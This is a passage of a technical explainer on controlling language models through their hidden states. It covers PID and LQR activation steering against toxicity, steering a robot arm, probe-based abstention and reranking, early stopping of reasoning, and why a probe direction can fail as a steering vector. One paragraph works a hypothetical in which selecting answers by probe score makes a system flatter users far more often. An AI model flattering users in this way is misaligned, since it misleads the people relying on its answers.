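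Skifstad and colleagues also built an online PID controller, which measures the error again for each prompt. It reached 0.80% in the Gemma model and 0.66% in the Llama model, barely better than the offline version, but 0.60% in the Qwen model, where the offline version had failed. These results suggest that live feedback matters most where the precomputed vectors work poorly. However, the online controller also has a different target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of live measurement.

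Controllers that use live readings predate PID Steering. *LiSeCo* (2024), by Emily Cheng and Carmen Amo Alonso, describes one that checks the hidden state at each generated token and moves it into a region that a linear model classifies as safe. A formula gives the required edit directly, much as with a cap. RE-CONTROL, introduced by Kong and colleagues the same year, trains a "value function" to estimate from a hidden state how good the finished reply will be. As the model writes, it shifts the hidden state in the direction that raises this estimate. RE-CONTROL resembles Plug and Play Language Models but uses a learned estimate of overall quality instead of a topic or sentiment score.

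RE-CONTROL depends heavily on the accuracy of its value function, and its repeated optimisation slows the model down. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes a successor that trains the value function on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It consistently outperformed RE-CONTROL and matched a strong fine-tuned baseline, though the size and number of its steps still need careful tuning.

### How Activation-LQR plans its corrections

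Activation-LQR calculates its gains from the network itself. For each layer, Skifstad and colleagues take the usual difference between the average hidden states for wanted and unwanted examples. The length of this difference is μ, and scaling it to length 1 gives a direction v. The readout is the feature strength v·z, where z is the hidden state at the last token position. The user chooses a multiplier λ, and the setpoint is β* = λμ, so it scales with the size of the difference at each layer.

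When v is a unit vector, the smallest edit to z that brings the readout v·z to its target β* is (β* − v·z)v. For example, if v = (1, 0), z = (1, 2) and β* = 4, the readout is 1, which is 3 below the target, so the smallest edit is (3, 0).

Making this edit at every layer would ignore what the following layers do to it. A layer might amplify the edit, shrink it or turn it towards another direction. To plan for this, Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer by a linear function near a reference path, which is the sequence of average hidden states on the wanted examples. If δz(k) is the distance of the current state from that path, then approximately

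δz(k + 1) = A(k)·δz(k) + u(k)

The matrix A(k), called the Jacobian, gives how much a small change in each entry of the layer's input changes each entry of its output. Here the push is applied after the layer, so A(k) does not multiply it.

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from the 1960s, then chooses the pushes that minimise the sum of two penalties over all layers. At each layer, δzᵀQδz penalises distance from the target path and uᵀRu penalises large pushes. The matrices Q and R set how much each counts. The calculation works backwards from the last layer, because the value of an early push depends on how the later layers transform it. The solution is u = −Kδz, with a separate gain matrix K for each layer.

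In one dimension, with a = 0.9 and equal penalties on error and push, the best gain is 0.45 just before the last layer and about 0.54 in the early layers of a deep network, because a correction there benefits more later layers. If the penalty on push is ten times as large, the early-layer gain falls to about 0.19.

To steer a single feature, Skifstad and colleagues set δz to −(β* − v·z)v, the deviation from the nearest state that meets the setpoint. The rule becomes

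u = (β* − v·z)Kv

If Kv = (0.5, 0.1) in the example above, the push is 3 × (0.5, 0.1) = (1.5, 0.3). The push includes a small second entry because later layers will convert some of it into the wanted feature. Since K and v are both fixed in advance, Kv is a fixed steering vector, and only its strength depends on the prompt. Activation-LQR is therefore close to ordinary steering while it runs, and most of its complexity is in choosing the vector.

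The rule has no integral term, so a persistent disturbance leaves an offset here too. With w = 0.2, the one-dimensional gains of 0.54 and 0.19 would leave permanent errors of about 0.31 and 0.68. The offset is partly by design, since LQR allows some error to keep the pushes smaller.

The setpoint also needs care, because λ = 1 sets the target at μ, the difference between the average projections of harmless and toxic text on v, rather than at the harmless average. If the projections average 10 for harmless text and 7 for toxic text, the target is 3, which is more toxic than either average. Defining the setpoint as a multiple of μ makes sense only if the unwanted examples project close to zero, or if the user finds a suitable λ by trial and error, as Skifstad and colleagues did.

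### What the error bound covers

Skifstad and colleagues prove a bound on how far the steered hidden state can stray from the reference path. Let C(k, j) be the largest factor by which the steered layers from j up to k can stretch a deviation. Then

‖δz(k)‖ ≤ C(k, 1)·‖δz(1)‖ + Σ C(k, i + 1)·(‖ε(i)‖ + ½L(i)·‖δz(i)‖²)

where the sum runs over the layers i before k. The first term is what remains of the deviation at the start. The sum collects the errors that each layer introduces, stretched or shrunk by the layers after it. One source of error, ε, is that the reference path consists of averages, and a layer does not turn one average exactly into the next. The other comes from the layer's curvature, which the linear approximation leaves out and L measures.

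If every steered layer at least halves the deviation it receives and adds at most 0.1 of new error, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or 0.2. If the layers amplify deviations instead, the bound grows with depth and soon becomes too large to be useful.

More seriously, the bound assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from the reference path, while the rule that Skifstad and colleagues use responds only to the projection on v. If v = (1, 0) and the state is off the path by (0, 3), the theorem's controller can correct the deviation, but the actual rule measures no error. A second result bounds the error in the feature strength itself, but its proof makes the same assumption and also requires the reference path to meet the setpoint at every layer, which an average of harmless examples generally won't do. The theorem gives a reason to expect LQR to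 handle moderate curvature, but it doesn't guarantee that the deployed method will.

Computing Jacobians is slow, so Skifstad and colleagues do it once and reuse the resulting gains for every prompt. To check whether one set is good enough, they compared the strongest directions of 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma 2, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. Scores reached about 0.8 in early and late layers, even for unrelated prompts, but only about 0.5 in the middle layers, even for prompts on the same topic. A score of 0.5 is well above chance, but it is weak support for treating a middle layer as the same linear function on every input. In further tests with adversarial and Japanese prompts, the bound on tracking error became looser, though the actual errors stayed stable.

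### What Activation-LQR gains and what it costs

Activation-LQR clearly beat both PID controllers on toxicity in three of the four models below. Perplexity here measures how improbable the generated text is under another model, Mistral 7B. Higher perplexity usually means less fluent text.

| Model | Toxic, unsteered | PID Steering | Online PID | Activation-LQR | Perplexity, unsteered → Activation-LQR | MMLU, unsteered → Activation-LQR |
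|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16% | 0.86% | 0.80% | 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 | 54.5% → 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14% | 0.70% | 0.66% | 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 | 66.0% → 67.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26% | 3.52% | 0.60% | 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 | 79.4% → 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.72% | not tested | 0.28% | 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 | 82.5% → 82.8% |

Knowledge scores barely changed, while perplexity rose by 37% in the Gemma model and by only 3% in the largest Qwen model. Perplexity rose most in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, from 8.96 to 22.35. The online PID controller raised that model's perplexity much further, to 376, which indicates gibberish.

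Skifstad and colleagues measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They multiplied the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model could not score well just by declining to answer. Activation-LQR raised this score from 48.6 to 67.8 in the Gemma model, from 46.2 to 63.6 in the Llama model, from 53.2 to 76.3 in Qwen 14B and from 55.3 to 84.7 in Qwen 32B.

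Here the larger models did much worse on general knowledge, with MMLU accuracy falling from 78.8% to 71.7% in Qwen 14B and from 82.8% to 75.4% in Qwen 32B. They got more trick questions right but more ordinary questions wrong, so they did not simply become more truthful. The steering directions also came from correct and incorrect answers to the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the test, so some of the improvement may be specific to those questions.

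The truthfulness figures do not allow a reliable comparison with PID Steering. Its results for the Gemma and Llama models are identical to two decimal places, including the margins of error, so at least one row was probably copied by mistake.

Comparing Activation-LQR with the online PID controller is also harder than it appears from the toxicity table. Skifstad and colleagues ran both at the same settings of λ on a tougher set of highly toxic prompts. With λ = 1, the Gemma model produced 4.5% toxic continuations under online PID and 12.4% under Activation-LQR. With λ = 2, the toxic share under online PID fell to zero, but the text became incoherent. Under Activation-LQR, the text was still mostly readable at λ = 2.5, and 1.0% of continuations were toxic.

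The same λ can produce different steering strengths, because the online PID controller has an integral term that drives the readout to its setpoint, while Activation-LQR gives up some accuracy to make smaller interventions. It is fairer to compare the two at similar text quality, which Skifstad and colleagues measured by the share of word pairs in the output that are distinct. This score drops when a model repeats itself. In the Gemma model, online PID at λ = 1.5 had 0.4% toxic continuations with a score of 0.58, while Activation-LQR at λ = 2.5 had 1.0% with a score of 0.56. In Llama 3, online PID had 2.7% with a score of 0.54, and Activation-LQR had 1.3% with a score of 0.55. The measure is crude, because gibberish can also score highly, but these results suggest that Activation-LQR's advantage depends on the model.

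Activation-LQR also slowed Llama 3's generation from 47 to 34 tokens per second on the same graphics card. The gain matrices took up 2 GB of memory, compared with 9.6 GB for the model. Much of this overhead looks avoidable, because one could compute the vector Kv for each layer in advance and discard the matrix.

*Activation Steering of Video Generation Models via Reduced-Order Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found that the matrices make the full LQR calculation infeasible for video generators, whose hidden states are orders of magnitude larger than those of language models. Its method applies LQR only within a small subspace, built from the differences between paired prompts with and without the target feature.

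Tests that use short continuations or single questions may also overstate how well steering methods work in general. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of methods on instruction-following, reasoning and multi-turn tool use. Steering often failed to produce the intended behaviour or damaged performance on the task. In all three models tested, prompting outperformed every steering method on instruction-following and on success in later turns. In one Qwen model, a steering method made slightly better first decisions about using a tool than prompting did (42.0% against 40.5%), but succeeded less often in the follow-up (16.3% against 24.5%). A setpoint controller could have the same problem, because keeping a readout on target does not ensure success on the task.

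### Holding a target from token to token

PID Steering and Activation-LQR both treat the network's layers as time steps. A controller can also treat generated tokens as time steps, so that a reading at one token affects the intervention at a later one. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested both arrangements in a model that generates music. The version that works across generation steps computes its error from live measurements of the features being controlled. The setpoint rises gradually over a number of beats, which avoids the sudden large error that applying the full target from the start would cause.

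*Right Token, Right Time* describes CLABS, a proportional-integral rule that sets how often to steer a language model. CLABS measures the projection on the steering direction in standard deviations from its usual value, and subtracts this from the setpoint to get the error. It then uses the current error and a moving average of recent errors to set the probability of steering the next token. A brief dip in the projection barely changes the average, but a sustained drift makes steering much more likely.

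Old errors drop out of the moving average, which limits the kind of overshoot shown in the earlier table. But if the error stays at 0.3, the average levels off at 0.3, while a true integral keeps growing until the push is strong enough to remove the error. Once the average levels off, the rule behaves like a proportional controller with a higher gain, so it can reduce a persistent offset but not eliminate it.

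*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) includes a proof that proportional control leaves such an offset when the readings are live. The paper concerns diffusion language models, which write text by refining a whole passage over many steps. In its model, a fraction γ of the reading carries over from one step to the next and a push of size 1 changes the reading by b. The error then settles at

e = c / (1 − γ + b·Kp)

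where c is zero only if the unsteered reading would have settled at the setpoint anyway. For γ = 0.9, b = 1, Kp = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the offset is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. Live measurement thus does not cure the problem that led Nguyen and colleagues to add an integral term. The controller in *Noise Out, Bias In* has one for the same reason.

### Steering a robot by its own movement

Robots offer a more natural setting for control theory because sensors can measure physical quantities such as speed and position. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They wanted the arm to move higher or faster without failing its task. Their method, CTRL-STEER, sets the activations of ten neurons in the model's MLP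 layers, chosen because their outputs promote words for movement such as "up", "left" and "forward".

A PID controller measures the height or speed of a simulated robot arm, compares it with a target and adjusts the strength of the intervention, up to a maximum of 20. The neurons affect the arm, and the arm's movement determines the next setting of the neurons. The controller reads the robot's motion rather than the network's hidden states, so this isn't a closed loop on an internal readout. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, receives the activations of ten neurons, its own last output and the time elapsed. Its training rewards both the wanted movement and success at the task.

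Averaged over four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the success rates were as follows.

| Intervention | Steering height | Steering speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 27.4% | 1.8% |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Reinforcement-learning controller | 73.9% | 76.1% |

The PID and learned controllers both preserved success, while strong fixed steering destroyed it, but neither controller changed the movement much on these tasks. The average speed was 14.2 cm/s without steering, 14.3 cm/s with the PID controller and 14.2 cm/s with the learned one. Average height stayed at about 0.79 m throughout. Because the arm has to come down to grasp things, Babu and colleagues prefer to measure how long and how far it stays above a threshold. The PID controller raised this measure by less than 2%. A moderate fixed strength of 10 did at least as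 well, raising it by about 6% with a success rate of 71.3%.

The speed controller may have had so little effect because its strength stayed low. The published settings include a target of 30 cm/s and a proportional gain of 4. If the error is measured in centimetres per second, a typical error of 15 gives a strength of 60, so the controller would stay at its maximum of 20, a strength that almost always failed when it was fixed. If the error is measured in metres per second, the same error is 0.15 and the strength stays around 2, even with the integral term summed over the 20-step control horizon. That is weaker than the mildest fixed setting in the study and fits the controller's high success rate much better.

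Two smaller tests give stronger evidence that feedback helps. On pick-and-place tasks from another dataset, BridgeData V2, both controllers raised the height measure from 39 to between 47 and 48, about as much as steering at a fixed strength of 20. The success rate was 46% with the PID controller and 48% with the learned one, compared with 40% without steering and 12.5% with fixed steering. In a different robot model, X-VLA, the learned controller more than doubled the height measure while the success rate stayed at about 60%, but the PID controller raised the measure by only 13%.

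The learned controller's success rates partly reflect its training. Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and rewarded it for completing that task, so it could learn to help the robot succeed as well as to steer it. Training also started from the PID controller's outputs. When they used a random start instead, success fell from 75% to 65%.

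## Using a readout to stop, select or extend a computation

A readout can also guide a network without changing its hidden states. The readout can determine whether the system returns an answer, which of several answers it returns, when it ends a chain of reasoning, or how much computation it uses for a question. These uses still form closed loops, because the decisions depend on the hidden states.

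Loops that use a readout to stop, select or extend a computation tolerate errors better than steering does. The network runs without intervention up to the decision, so its hidden states stay in the range its probes were trained on. A wrong reading also affects only one decision, instead of spreading through later layers and tokens. If a probe carries no information, using it to choose among four finished answers is the same as choosing at random. That is no worse than asking the model once, whereas steering along a meaningless direction can ruin the text.

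Selection can greatly change a system's behaviour without changing the model. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers flatter the user, and a probe always scores flattering answers higher. If the software samples four answers, returns the one with the highest score and discards the rest unseen, users get flattery 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the time, about three times as often as without selection.

### Predicting errors in a looped model

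Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried seven uses of such readouts on Ouro, a looped language model. A looped model runs each token through the same layers several times, feeding the output of the last layer back into the first. Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, which it applies four times per token. This looping is part of the architecture and needs no probe, but a probe can read the hidden states from each of the four passes.

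The main test used logic questions that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. A linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct, using hidden states from three layers on all four loops, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin left out responses that had already stated a conclusion within those 48 tokens.

On 412 held-out answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 76% of the time (an AUROC of 0.758). Token confidence, based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, had an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

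To check whether the probe was only recognising hard questions, Kirin generated 1,164 more questions from the two hardest levels and added six facts about each question, such as the length of the proof, to the token-confidence baseline. The baseline now scored 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and the two together 0.734. The 95% interval for the gain of 0.053 over the baseline runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the hidden states may add nothing beyond the difficulty of the question. The comparison puts the probe at some disadvantage, because one of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question.

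Question difficulty can't explain all of the probe's performance, however. When Kirin compared a correct and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, against 52% for the baseline. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, but in only 52% of the others. The probe may mostly detect a model rushing to a conclusion.

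A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe, which suggests that much of this information is available without access to hidden states. The same-question test was also inconclusive on school maths problems (53%) and on another version of Ouro (57%).

### Judging finished answers

Abstention helped most clearly. The software returns only the answers that the probe scores highest and withholds the rest. When it returned 70% of 614 held-out answers, 92.6% of the returned answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers by surface features such as length and token confidence. That is about 32 wrong answers instead of 50 among the 430 returned.

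The abstention probe read nearly the whole answer, up to the line that gives the final choice. In one large batch, 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe was often assessing a stated conclusion rather than predicting one. Adding the 48-token probe to a baseline that used the length, confidence and agreement of four finished answers gave no measurable improvement. The 48-token probe's remaining advantage is that it can be used before those answers are finished.

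For reranking, Kirin sampled four answers per question and used a probe to choose one. On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect samples, the probe picked a correct answer 34 times, while random choice would average 23. But a selector that used only length and formatting succeeded 35 times. Most groups contained an answer with no readable conclusion, usually because it had run out of space, and avoiding that answer was often enough to get a correct one. With four readable answers per question, the probe succeeded on 27 of 32 questions and the length-and-formatting selector on 24, a difference too small to show which is better.

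A probe can also do worse than chance when its task changes. Kirin had trained other probes to rank candidate answers, many of which came from public datasets. In a small test on 16 questions, these probes had an AUROC of 0.35 to 0.48 at identifying which of the model's own answers were correct, where chance is 0.5. Returning the highest-scoring answer would then be no better than choosing at random, and could be worse.

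### Dropping branches and adding loops

Pruning drops unpromising attempts before they finish. Kirin first tried this inside Ouro's loops. It copied the computation into branches, changed each branch's hidden state slightly, and used probes to select at most eight to continue. On nine tasks not used to train the probes, the best branch was kept in 96 of 99 rounds. However, the test can't show whether the probes prune better than chance, because in 35 of the 48 tasks overall, every branch ended with the same score and no choice could have been wrong.

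A second version pruned ordinary sampled answers, so it did not alter hidden states. It started six answers per question, kept the two that scored highest after 80 tokens, and returned the one that a probe scored higher at the end. On 180 hard questions, 45.6% of the returned answers were correct, a higher accuracy than 95% of random prunings achieved. Using the same probe to select from three finished answers gave 40.6%, and selecting from four gave 42.2%. The intervals around pruning's gains over these two baselines include zero, and pruning would have generated slightly more tokens than finishing three answers (868 per question against 814).

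The probe's errors in choosing among samples seem to limit accuracy more than a lack of correct answers does. At least one of the three samples was correct for 75.0% of the questions, but the probe selected a correct answer for only 40.6%.

Extra computation helped Ouro, but the readouts did not identify which questions needed it. On 50 held-out questions with two attempts each, the model solved 38% with one loop per token, 84% with two, 86% with three and 80% with four. Kirin trained a probe on the first loop's hidden states to predict how many loops each question needed. The control randomly assigned the same mix of loop counts to the questions 100 times.

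The probe did not beat the top 5% of random assignments at any of 19 computing budgets. Ouro's built-in exit gate, which learned during training when to stop looping, did so at one budget, scoring 88% against 86.1%, a difference of about one question in 50. Most of the improvement came with the second loop, so there may have been little left to gain from allocating loops better.

### Failed attempts to produce better answers

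The other three uses changed the hidden states or the weights, and none gave a reliable gain. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including using the probe's weights, the average difference between successful and unsuccessful answers, the gradient of a probe's score, and three small trained adapters that computed the change to the hidden states. Steering changed the outputs but did not consistently improve success.

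One adapter, trained by reinforcement learning, raised the reward during training. On 12 held-out tasks with four samples each, it gave 23 correct answers out of 48 (47.9%), compared with 22 (45.8%) for a random direction and 21 (43.8%) without steering.

These results are weak evidence against steering in general. Several directions were tested on only six tasks, and Kirin kept the strength at or below 0.02, so stronger steering might have had more effect. The directions might also have been usable only for detecting success, not for causing it.

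In the branching experiment, Kirin perturbed copies of the computation and let them finish, to look for correct answers that ordinary sampling would miss. On four tasks, the perturbed branches found a correct answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for the same number of ordinary samples.

Kirin trained the model lightly, adding a small set of trainable weights and keeping the original weights frozen. The training paired a fixed direction with correct answers and its opposite with wrong ones, while a control version used shuffled signs. Adding the direction after training raised success on 90 questions by 0.8 percentage points in the unshuffled version and lowered it by 1.1 points in the control, a difference well within the margin of error. Training also lowered the model's ordinary accuracy, by 9.4 points in the unshuffled version and 7.2 points in the control.

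Overall, the readouts helped to judge answers but not to produce them. This fits the idea that selection tolerates errors better, but the comparison is imperfect because the abstention test had 614 answers, while the steering tests had far fewer and used directions from older probes. All seven uses were tested on models from a single family, with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

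Researchers have tested early stopping much more broadly. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they often keep checking an answer they have already settled on. A probe can read the hidden states at intervals, and when its score is high enough, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning. The model then writes its answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether the intermediate answers in a chain of reasoning were correct. Stopping the reasoning once the probe predicted that an answer was correct cut the number of tokens by 24% without reducing accuracy.

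In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions. Simple probes on single tokens performed near chance, so they used a probe that learns how much weight to give each token so far. Stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the performance. The software returned the probe's prediction as the answer, so the readout replaced the model's final step as well as ending its reasoning.

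A chain of thought often has an identifiable point after which more reasoning rarely changes the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains off after each sentence and forced the model to answer. Confidence in the answer usually jumped at a single sentence, on average closer to the middle of the chain than to the end. They then trained a probe to recognise this point from hidden states.

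On competition maths problems, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. The probe also worked on other kinds of question, but not always well. On logic puzzles, it saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Scalena and colleagues warn that even a few premature stops may be unacceptable in medicine or law.

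*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports better transfer. A generic probe, trained without data from the test sets, did about as well as probes trained for each task. In many settings, using a probe to decide when to stop saved 500 to 900 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%.

### Whether a probe beats a fixed budget

A probe used for early stopping can look more useful than it is if it is compared only with full reasoning, since cutting off every question after the same number of tokens also saves computation. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared several stopping rules on Qwen3-8B in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*. They counted a question as lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly but the stopped model did not. They tuned each rule to save as many tokens as possible while losing at most 5% of all questions.

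| Stopping rule | Tokens saved, MATH-500 | Tokens saved, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Same token budget for every question | 13.7% | 31.1% |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 14.1% | 18.9% |
| Classifier on the model's provisional answers | 25.2% | 26.0% |

The hidden-state probe only matched the fixed budget on maths and was clearly worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It was a simple probe of one layer, with an AUROC of about 0.7, so a stronger one might do better. But given this result, a saving of 14% or even 19% does not by itself show that reading hidden states is worthwhile.

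Part of the problem may be the stopping rule. Most methods stop when the current answer is likely enough to be correct, whereas Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, argue that they should compare stopping with continuing. If A is the chance of a correct answer now, the value V of the current position is

V = max{A, E[V′] − λ·ΔL}

where V′ is the value after the next reasoning step, E means the expected value, ΔL is the number of tokens in that step, and λ is the cost of a token. The best rule stops when A is at least as large as the second term.

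For example, suppose two unfinished chains each have a 30% chance of a correct answer. Another 200 tokens would raise the first chain's chance to 90% but leave the second's at 30%. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each token carries a penalty of 0.001, continuing is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for the first chain and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 for the second, while stopping is worth 0.3 for either. The first chain should therefore continue and the second should stop, but a threshold on the current chance of correctness gives the same decision for both.

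Ehab and colleagues trained a stopping rule based on this principle, using a linear readout and a fine-tuned copy of the model's last two layers. Averaged over three maths benchmarks, the rule shortened the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model by 24%, while accuracy fell from 71.4% to 71.1%. A correctness probe of the same design shortened it by 11%, with accuracy at 70.8%. The new rule's advantage was less clear on gpt-oss-20b, a more concise OpenAI model, where it shortened reasoning by 11% and lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 82.7%. The correctness probe shortened that model's reasoning by 2% and lowered accuracy to 83.9%.

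### Failures of early stopping

Published stopping methods can fail badly on new models. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, not the PID Steering group) retrained two hidden-state methods and tested them on five models. On maths and science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model got 74.9% right with full reasoning and 29.7% with none. One method, Thought Calibration, reduced its accuracy to 55.3%. The other, TERMINATOR, reduced it to 28.6%, slightly worse than not reasoning at all. The main failure was stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer. Some of the loss may come from the retraining, but a method this sensitive to retraining would be risky to deploy.

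Even perfect stopping would mostly save tokens rather than improve answers. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) tested an ideal rule that uses the correct answer to stop each chain at its best point. This rule saved 39% of the tokens but improved accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points in a 7-billion-parameter model. No practical rule it tested both improved accuracy and reduced token use.

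Early stopping also interferes with the network slightly, because it inserts an end-of-reasoning marker where the model would not have written one. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes continue reasoning in the answer, and that this extra reasoning gets longer as the stop saves more tokens. Increasing the model's attention to the inserted marker reduced the problem. The problem varies widely between models. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, nearly half of the earliest stops in a small Qwen model showed signs of continued reasoning, but almost none did in gpt-oss-20b.

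A stopping rule's error rate can also rise when the questions change. When Dong and colleagues moved their classifier on provisional answers from one benchmark to another without retuning it, it lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 cases, and 45% in the worst case. A fixed budget exceeded the limit just as often. Retuning on the new questions brought the losses back under 5%, but an operator first has to notice the problem and can't see it in the returned answers. Dong and colleagues therefore recommend regularly letting the model finish its reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.

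## Why a direction that detects a property may fail to change it

A loop often reads and writes the hidden state along the same direction. Caps usually do this, and so does anyone who reuses a probe's weights as a steering vector. This is the most common way for a loop to fail, because the direction that best detects a property can be a poor one for changing it. For example, when Kirin steered Ouro along probe weights, success did not reliably improve, although similar probes were useful for judging answers.

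A direction that detects a property may fail to change it for both statistical and causal reasons. A probe's weights have to compensate for noise, but a steering vector does not. A probe can also detect something that later layers never use.

### How noise tilts the best detector

Suppose that hidden states with a property and hidden states without it form two clouds of the same shape, and that their averages differ by δ. The covariance matrix Σ describes the shape. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and its other cells record how pairs of entries vary together. A linear probe with weights w gives the two classes average scores that differ by w·δ, while the scores within each class have a variance of wᵀΣw. The best linear detector makes the difference as large as possible relative to the spread, so it maximises

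(w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that Σw must be a multiple of δ. Only the direction of w matters, so the solution is

w = Σ⁻¹δ

If δ = (2, 0.5) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25), the two entries vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The detector divides each entry of δ by the corresponding variance, giving (2/4, 0.5/0.25) = (0.5, 2). So δ lies mostly along the first entry and the detector mostly along the second. The angle between them is about 62 degrees (cosine 2/4.25 ≈ 0.47).

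The detector's weights are suited to detection. The two entries have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the classes differ by exactly one standard deviation in each, so both entries are equally informative. The second entry's standard deviation is a quarter of the first's, so it needs four times the weight to count equally. If both classes are normally distributed, this detector ranks a random state with the property above a random state without it 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a projection on δ.

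The same weights are a bad choice for steering. Adding δ to the average state without the property gives the average state with it. The vector (0.5, 2) has the same length as δ, but adding it covers only a quarter of the difference in the first entry and four times the difference in the second, which takes the state outside its natural range. If later layers respond only to movement along δ, adding this vector has 47% of the effect of adding δ, yet the probe's score rises by 4.25, more than twice the normal difference of 2 between the classes, so the readout alone would overstate the effect.

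A detector can give weight to an entry that contains no signal, because that entry helps cancel noise it shares with other entries. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another that picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first isolates the brain signal, so the best weights are (1, −1), although the signal appears in the sensors as (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

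They also give a remedy, which is to multiply the weights by the covariance. In the example above, Σw = (4 × 0.5, 0.25 × 2) = (2, 0.5), which equals δ. Anyone with labelled hidden states can also compute δ directly, so the statistical problem is easy to fix. It doesn't arise if the noise is equally large in every direction, because Σ⁻¹δ then points the same way as δ.

### Readouts of by-products

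Even editing the hidden state along δ may not change the behaviour. Suppose that two entries of the hidden state both record whether a text is in French, but later layers use only the first entry to choose the next word. Both entries predict French output equally well, yet editing the second changes nothing. A readout is causal if changing the hidden state along it changes the behaviour. A readout of the second entry is only correlational, because it varies with the behaviour without influencing it. Telling the two kinds apart requires an intervention or an analysis of what later layers do with the state, because no number of labelled hidden states is enough to distinguish them.

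In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call this mismatch a "predict/control discrepancy" and suggest how attention might produce it. They imagine a layer that uses a matrix A to copy information about the previous word into the current word's hidden state. If the direction v marks the current word as toxic, Av marks the previous word as toxic. A probe trained on prompts that end in a harmless word such as "the" could learn Av. But later layers may give more weight to v when choosing the next word, so removing Av might have little effect. The example is speculative, but it shows how a network could contain several directions that detect the same concept well but affect the output very differently.

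It can be hard to tell what a probe has found. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters 400 patient cases, of which 144 described a hazard. A probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of the hazards. They then built a steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state on hazards the model had missed from the average on those it had caught. The vector's cosine similarity with the direction that detected hazards was 0.50. At the highest strength, steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made 4 of the 65 correct replies wrong. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected five and made five wrong, no better than a random direction.

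The gap between what the probe detected and what the model reported is probably smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues searched the replies for keywords, and a refined search raised the share of hazards counted as flagged from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task than intended, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of each case would have an AUROC of 0.83. Writing style is a by-product in the sense above, and pushing a hidden state towards a physician's style would not make the model flag an emergency.

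### What later layers respond to

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculate how much a small push v changes the total probability of the words that express a concept. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the hidden state into changes in the scores of all possible next words. Let r be a list with a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The change in probability is then approximately

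σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

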